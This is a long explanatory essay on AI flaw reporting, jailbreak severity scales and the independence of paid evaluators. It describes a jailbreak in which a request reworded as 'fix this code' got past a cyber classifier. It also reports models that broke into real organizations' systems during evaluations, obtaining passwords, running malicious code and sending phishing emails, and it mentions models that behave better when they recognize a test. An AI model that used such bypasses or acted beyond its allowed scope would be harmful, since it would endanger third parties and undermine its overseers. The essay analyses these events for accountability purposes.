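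The companies may also disagree with her about how serious the jailbreak is, and a student with no contacts can hardly expect better treatment than a well-connected tester gets. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others, but he finds that developers still dispute how serious a flaw is, decide on their own when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act on a finding.

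Her last difficulty is deciding when to publish. The first company may block the jailbreak in a week while the fourth takes six months, and publishing before then would endanger the fourth company's users. Even after all four have finished, a reworded version may still work, because a model's weaknesses are hard to fix completely.

CERT/CC has handled some AI vulnerabilities, and in 2024 specialists published lessons from coordinating such cases. But it accepts only vulnerabilities, so it would not take a report about a chatbot that scores job applicants unfairly. Few of the AI researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* knew that CERT/CC existed. The paper, which has two co-authors who work at CERT/CC, concludes that people reporting AI flaws have yet to make full use of the established coordinators.

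### Twelve forms

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and several of the same colleagues, had already called for standard reports, company programs that would accept every kind of flaw, and a shared way to distribute reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* ("Flaw Reporting for AI") is an attempt to build that shared distribution system.

The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Then, between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers.

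The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, from Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. These six give an idea of the range:

| System | Whose products | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Fields (required) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | No | 7 (4) |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 9–20 (5) |
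| Google's AI reward program | Google's | Vulnerabilities | No | 10–12 (8–9) |
| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 23–29 (13) |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | No | 28–45 (18–20) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | Incidents | No | 53 (15) |

The researchers identified five problems:

- People can't find the right form. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had ways to report flaws, and it was often unclear what would happen to a report afterwards.
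- The systems accept different flaws and sort them into different categories. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward program.
- The forms often leave out what engineers need to know. A flaw in Claude may depend on the version and on whether the person used Anthropic's website or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
- Reports tend to stay where they arrive. Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organizations in some way, but there was little evidence that AI developers told competitors about flaws that their models might share.
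- Few systems explain what to do when the evidence itself is illegal.

Child sexual abuse material is the main example of illegal evidence. In some places, possessing it is a crime regardless of intent, and the law can apply to AI-generated images. A tester who gets an image generator to produce such a picture can't safely save it or attach it to a report as proof. Following most of the usual advice about good reports, such as including the exact output, could get the tester arrested. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about this on its form, though Google directs people to a separate route for illegal content.

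FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process, and the reporter sees where to report it instead. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, as a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and the companies, which wanted detail.

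The finished report is a machine-readable file. If the reporter only downloads it, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The reporter can also have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the system suggests recipients based on the product named in the report. The student could use it to notify four companies and CERT/CC with one form.

It would tell the student where to send a report, but it wouldn't make the recipients open it, agree on how severe the flaw is or keep an embargo. Sending an unrepaired jailbreak to a dozen inboxes also makes a leak more likely. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could abuse the system and that small developers may struggle to connect to it.

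FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when the paper came out in 2026. Security researchers had tried early versions by filing reports about flaws they had already found. Several organizations had promised to connect to it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped design it. But the paper gives no count of real reports sent through the system and leaves it to future research to test whether the system speeds up repairs. The people who found the existing forms inadequate were also proposing their own, although the field counts are easy to check.

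### June 9 to 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone could use Fable 5, which came with classifiers meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic told CyberScoop that testers inside and outside the company had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

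Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives the fullest account of what followed, nearly all of it from unnamed people on either side. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks, which leaves unclear whether officials had contacted Amazon first.

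The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection.

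By Anthropic's account, a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even if they were inside the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and it got its first error at 9:59 p.m.

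### "Fix this code"

The administration believed that Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and reached abilities in Mythos that threatened national security. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because none was as capable as Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said nothing would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the issue.

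Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, thought there had been no jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and wrote some new code with vulnerabilities planted in it. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

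Moussouris argued that programmers need to be able to make this request. A bug has to be found before it can be fixed, so a model that can't find vulnerabilities can't fix them either. She saw no way to remove the ability without making the model worse at defense, and pointed out that foreign models beyond the reach of American export controls would soon be just as capable.

Anthropic took a position between these two. It accepted that the request had got past a safeguard, but said it had deliberately set that safeguard to block some harmless requests as well. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and says Fable 5 had a larger one than any earlier model. On this account, the Amazon researchers' request fell within the margin, and they got nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

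Anthropic tested that claim by giving the same material to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The passages Willison quotes from Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, don't mention that code. All eight models that Anthropic lists could produce the same exploit, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

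These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, though the company with the most to lose ran them. They are weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because they used known and planted bugs and so didn't check whether "fix this code" would have led Fable 5 to bugs that only a model as capable as Mythos could find. To check, someone could take real software in which Mythos had found a serious bug that weaker models missed, ask Fable 5 to fix the code without saying where to look, and see whether it repaired that bug. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test. If Fable 5 had repaired the bug, the administration would have had a stronger case, though Moussouris's objection about defenders would still have applied.

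Moussouris was somewhat independent of Anthropic. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, and she serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose who saw the paper, and the public couldn't read it to check her description.

She was also one of dozens of security specialists who signed an open letter on Monday, June 15, asking the administration to "Free Fable". BitsMinds, summarizing TechCrunch's reporting, puts the number at 76 and names Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd. The letter showed that respected people thought the order would hurt defenders, but it is little help in judging whether the jailbreak was real, since Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories hadn't read the paper. Senator Mark Warner asked whether the administration was acting on security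 grounds or out of hostility toward Anthropic.

### The terms of restoration

The government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

Claude Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. Moussouris, who wants defenders to have wide access as soon as possible, complained after the restoration about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders."

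Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Fortune (2026) saw these steps as a way to avoid future delays. Anthropic presented them as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how many the government had demanded.

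The most useful change for outside testers was a new HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. A student who found a jailbreak for writing malicious software now had a place to report it at one of the four companies.

Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should block includes penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work. Anthropic acknowledges that these are part of security professionals' normal work, but intends to block them until it can better identify people with a legitimate purpose. Its list of what Fable 5 should allow includes "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities".

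### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale after working with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for informative findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modeled on CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities.

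Before Anthropic published its draft, Mozilla's 0DIN program already had a scoring system, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, that rates a jailbreak as more severe when it works on models from more vendors and on more models overall. After Anthropic's draft came out, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework.

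| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum's framework, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Compared with tools already available; a zero ends the scoring at CJS-0 | 0 if existing tools do as well, 3 if the model performs as if it had no safeguards |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | 0 for a single use, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
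| Effort needed | How much work and skill with AI it takes to launch an attack | 0 if an expert has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | 0 if finding it takes great expense or special access, 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Status | Early draft | Open for comment until December 21, 2026, and not yet recommended for use |

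On both scales, the attacker's gain matters most. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today scores zero because every scanner can find the bug.

By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0, since many other models could do the same thing. That rating means less than it seems to, because Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and had argued throughout that the comparison with other models mattered most. Someone at the White House might have preferred a scale that also measured how easily the safeguard was bypassed.

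Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also means that one careless developer can lower the scores of jailbreaks found in other developers' models. If a competitor releases a model that writes malicious software for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets the same software from a well-guarded model gives an attacker nothing new. The low score would be accurate, but the well-guarded model would still have a broken safeguard, and a later version might have more dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum partly anticipates this by warning that a score of zero is no reason to ignore a jailbreak.

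Neither draft has a separate score for how many companies a jailbreak affects. 0DIN's system would give the student's discovery points for that, which would help a coordinator decide which reports to handle first. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers can raise a score above the calculated result, for instance when a repair will take a long time, but can't lower it. That should make it harder for a company to play down its own embarrassing flaws, although the company still does the initial scoring.

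Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks. A tester who finds racial bias or bad medical advice has no equivalent scale to use. The scales also don't specify who should be told about a jailbreak. Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant ones, but its published commitments don't include notifying other developers.

### What a score and a coordinator could have changed

In June, officials used "jailbreak" for any way past Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic cared about whether the bypass led to something dangerous. A shared scale would have required both sides to assess what Amazon's technique let an attacker do that he couldn't do already.

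Anthropic answered on the first day, June 12, that GPT-5.5 could do as well, but officials had little reason to take the company's word for it. A neutral coordinator could have given Amazon's report to Anthropic and the government at the same time, then asked an outside laboratory to repeat the tests. This might have taken a day or two, since the tests involved a few known bugs and models that anyone could use. Outsiders could then have run the harder test on Fable 5 as well, under an embargo to keep the technique from criminals.

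A coordinator can help only if people use it, and Amazon might have bypassed one because it had direct access to senior officials. Even a quick test would have taken a day or two, and somebody would have had to decide whether to keep Fable 5 online in the meantime. They would have had to weigh cutting off people defending their networks against a small chance that attackers had a powerful new tool, and severity scores aren't designed to make that comparison.

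A low score also would not have restored trust between Anthropic and the administration, or answered Warner's suspicion about motives. An official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, whatever its safeguards. One person described this to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Congress and the courts should decide whether the government should have that power.

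It is also unclear who could act as the neutral coordinator. CAISI has the skills, and by Anthropic's account its researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it is part of the department that issued the order. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Moussouris says will coordinate scanning, check findings and decide what to repair first. Like CAISI, it would have difficulty being neutral in a dispute with the White House. CERT/CC comes closest, because it already works with competing vendors and has no model to sell. It would need a reporting form that accepts more than vulnerabilities, and enough people to test a jailbreak on four companies' models within days.

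## July to December 2026: the independence of paid evaluators

An AI company usually chooses and pays its outside evaluator, and decides what the evaluator may examine and for how long. It often also has a say in what the evaluator publishes. The company could use these powers to pick an evaluator that rarely finds much, or to keep an embarrassing report private. It may not need to use them, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract can guess which findings the company would welcome.

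Time pressure can weaken a test even when everyone is honest. Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for the leading laboratories, typically runs thousands of simulated attacks in 48 to 72 hours. In 2026, models under test in its environments broke into real companies' systems, and the public learned about it as one customer after another chose to speak.

### Dan Geer and Arthur Andersen

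In a well-known computer security case, a consultant criticized a client. On September 24, 2003, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's monopoly was a risk to security. Dan Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, the company L0pht had become part of, and Microsoft was an @stake client. The next day @stake announced he no longer worked there.

The company's explanations conflicted. Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, reports that @stake said it had not known about the paper until it was published on Wednesday, and that Geer's last day had been Tuesday. If both statements were true, the paper could not have been the reason he left. But an unnamed @stake official told Computerworld, in a story copied to the Full Disclosure mailing list, that the company had fired Geer over "ethics and respect for clients".

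Both companies denied that Microsoft had asked for the dismissal, and nobody has shown that Microsoft intervened. Geer thought a powerful client might not need to ask. Fisher (2003) reports in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* that Geer had also invited nine academics to sign the paper, and that all declined. Geer said they feared for their funding, though one of them gave other reasons. Whether or not Microsoft intervened, the dismissal would have been a warning to other consultants who had doubts about a client.

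Company auditing offers a second precedent and a partial remedy. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning even more from it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from management to independent board members, though the company still pays for the audit.

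### The accidents in Irregular's tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to break-ins at three real organizations. In the most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious code that Claude had written ran on 15 real systems.

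All six runs involved an Irregular test environment. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the environment was connected. Models from Google, Meta and OpenAI also attacked real systems during Irregular's tests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic later found |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
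| July 23–24 | Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations and finds its three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the three organizations |
| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes, and Meta confirms its case the same week |
| September 18 | Bloomberg reports Google's confirmation |

Irregular provided the environment, so it had the most direct duty to know what the environment was connected to. Anthropic, which had written the false instructions, blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledged that either could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs. It also said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to run an engineering review, but it doesn't settle what the two companies owed the organizations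 their test had harmed.

Neither client nor contractor noticed for about three months. Irregular said that such incidents happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run, and that logs of simulated attacks look suspicious anyway. Anthropic's figures give a rate of about 1 run in 23,500. Reading 1,000 of its transcripts at random would have given only about a 4 percent chance of finding one of the six, so checking the network before the runs would have been much more effective than reading samples afterwards.

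The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident that summer. It deliberately gave models internet access to make a test realistic. It told them which networks to attack but not how they could use the rest of the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. In others, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real software developers, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. So a tester that doesn't depend on developers' fees can also lose control of a model. But AISI detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

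### Who told the public

Anthropic published three days after telling Irregular, and OpenAI published six days after Irregular told it. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but Google's confirmation came about seven weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the press had treated the break-ins as separate failures at several companies, although much of the problem lay with one supplier.

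Irregular could have corrected that impression early. On August 7, Martin reported that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company deliberately published its account after its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. A contractor has good reason to let clients describe their own incidents, but Irregular could have published the number of affected clients and the dates without naming anyone.

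Outside experts criticized Irregular's account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as saying that nothing in the account was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The account gave no total number of incidents and no dates for the promised improvements. Irregular argued that the cases were not materially separate because they had the same cause, and Woodward replied that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. AISI, by comparison, named the models, said how many events there were and when it detected them, and committed to an independent review.

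AISI's openness fits the idea that a tester without paying clients can speak more freely, though two organizations are too few to prove it. Anthropic was also open, although it had the most to lose commercially. The organizations whose systems the models broke into were in the weakest position, since they had not agreed to any test. The two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

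### What the companies changed

Irregular disabled the evaluation and expanded its manual review of what models do during tests. It also planned to write down each test's setup with the customer and to check before every run that its fictional company names did not match real ones. Anthropic promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and to examine its contractors' safeguards more rigorously. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access, when a test must stop and who must hear about an accident.

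Kahn reports that Gray Swan has both its own staff and outsiders attack its simulated environments to see whether a model could escape from them. Other evaluators could copy this precaution.

*AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, proposes that contracts require each evaluation to leave a record of the version and settings used. The usual rules of engagement assume that the test environment works as both sides believe. With such a record, an evaluator that discovered a fault three months later could tell every client whose tests had run on the faulty setup. This clause would have helped Irregular's customers in July, but to help anyone else it would also need to specify when the evaluator may warn non-clients.

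### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These "embedded evaluators" could observe training, question staff and examine how the company uses a model internally. On September 29 both companies joined the White House accord, a voluntary agreement by AI companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

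| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Anthropic | Not announced | Like an employee's | METR will publish its risk assessments |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Like an employee's | No settled standard |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | OpenAI | Not announced | Short of an employee's, in Mowshowitz's judgment | Under terms that cover redactions |
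| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open | Left open |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. Besides METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and talking to other organizations, including Hugging Face.

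Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture could meet those criteria and still want to protect a profitable partnership. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts much the same combination of auditing and other business.

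OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought all four were good choices and welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make them. But he argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which calls for less than Altman promised.

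The accord leaves the difficult choices to the companies, and an earlier agreement gives reason for caution. In a July 2023 agreement with the White House, leading AI companies promised to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but Stanford HAI found more than a year later that they had kept this promise unevenly.

A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely its staff could talk to evaluators. The company fired three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders have no good way to judge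 it. But an evaluator who is allowed to interview employees will learn less if those employees think that speaking candidly could get them fired.

### Standards from the evaluators

A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, described by Tom's Guide, that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. This rule would probably bar Accenture from that role at Anthropic. It would still allow an evaluator whose only large client is the laboratory, so a limit on the share of income from any one developer would also be useful.

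Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims, try to confirm or disprove each one, and publish the results. For example, if a company claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do on its internal network, an evaluator could look for agents that the monitors miss. This gives readers a clearer answer than a general statement that outsiders reviewed the company's safety. A company could still make only claims that are easy to defend, so the evaluator should also be free to point out what those claims leave out.

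Evaluators with greater access need stronger security, because being able to use an unreleased model makes them a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that hackers targeted it in early May and systematically probed its public systems. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. After a separate incident, METR tightened its rules on where staff may keep passwords and data, and began reviewing the security of applications before researchers put them online. A small nonprofit may find this level of protection hard to afford.

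### Whether a partner can criticize

The case for partnership is strongest where the danger arises before a model's release. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about how a company supervises a model that its own staff use, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument is still sound, because nobody outside Anthropic could have found six bad runs among 141,006 private transcripts.

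Investigating an accident requires even more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The investigators would also try to trace the behavior to particular training runs, and a full investigation could take months. Anthropic offered METR all the transcripts from its three incidents and the ability to query the relevant models.

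Outsiders with less access have to rely more on the developer's own work. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it tested whether criminals could retrain the model to be dangerous. The experiments were expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the experiments. Experts can spot a badly designed experiment this way, but they may not notice if the developer has left out an inconvenient result.

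METR's record with Anthropic is the best evidence against the strong form of the claim, made by critics of partnership, that an evaluator who depends on a laboratory will soften its findings. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted version. METR thought the evidence was generally presented clearly but questioned the reasoning in several places. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's tests were sensitive enough to detect a badly behaved model that knew it was being tested.

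METR remained Anthropic's partner after publicly criticizing the company's reasoning. It published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September and another review of Anthropic's risk reporting on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced its employee-like access.

That is still only one evaluator and one developer, and METR's published disagreements concerned the quality of an argument. Telling a laboratory to withhold a product worth billions of dollars would strain the relationship more. The public record also omits any criticisms an evaluator chose not to make and any evaluators a laboratory passed over because they seemed difficult. Geer lost his job over a paper he had written outside his consulting work, and nobody can know how many other consultants kept quiet as a result.

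METR also shows that money is only part of the problem. An evaluator that funds itself still needs the developer to grant it access, and would have much less to publish without it. Working for several of the few leading laboratories helps a little, because the evaluator could continue its work if it lost one.

Access and independence would conflict less if the developer gave up some control. A common fund could pay evaluators, and a body outside the company could choose them. The contract could let the developer remove dangerous details and trade secrets from a report, but not its conclusions, and require the evaluator to list everything it asked to see but was refused. Uninvited researchers could then check some of the findings on the released model, if the company let them keep their accounts.
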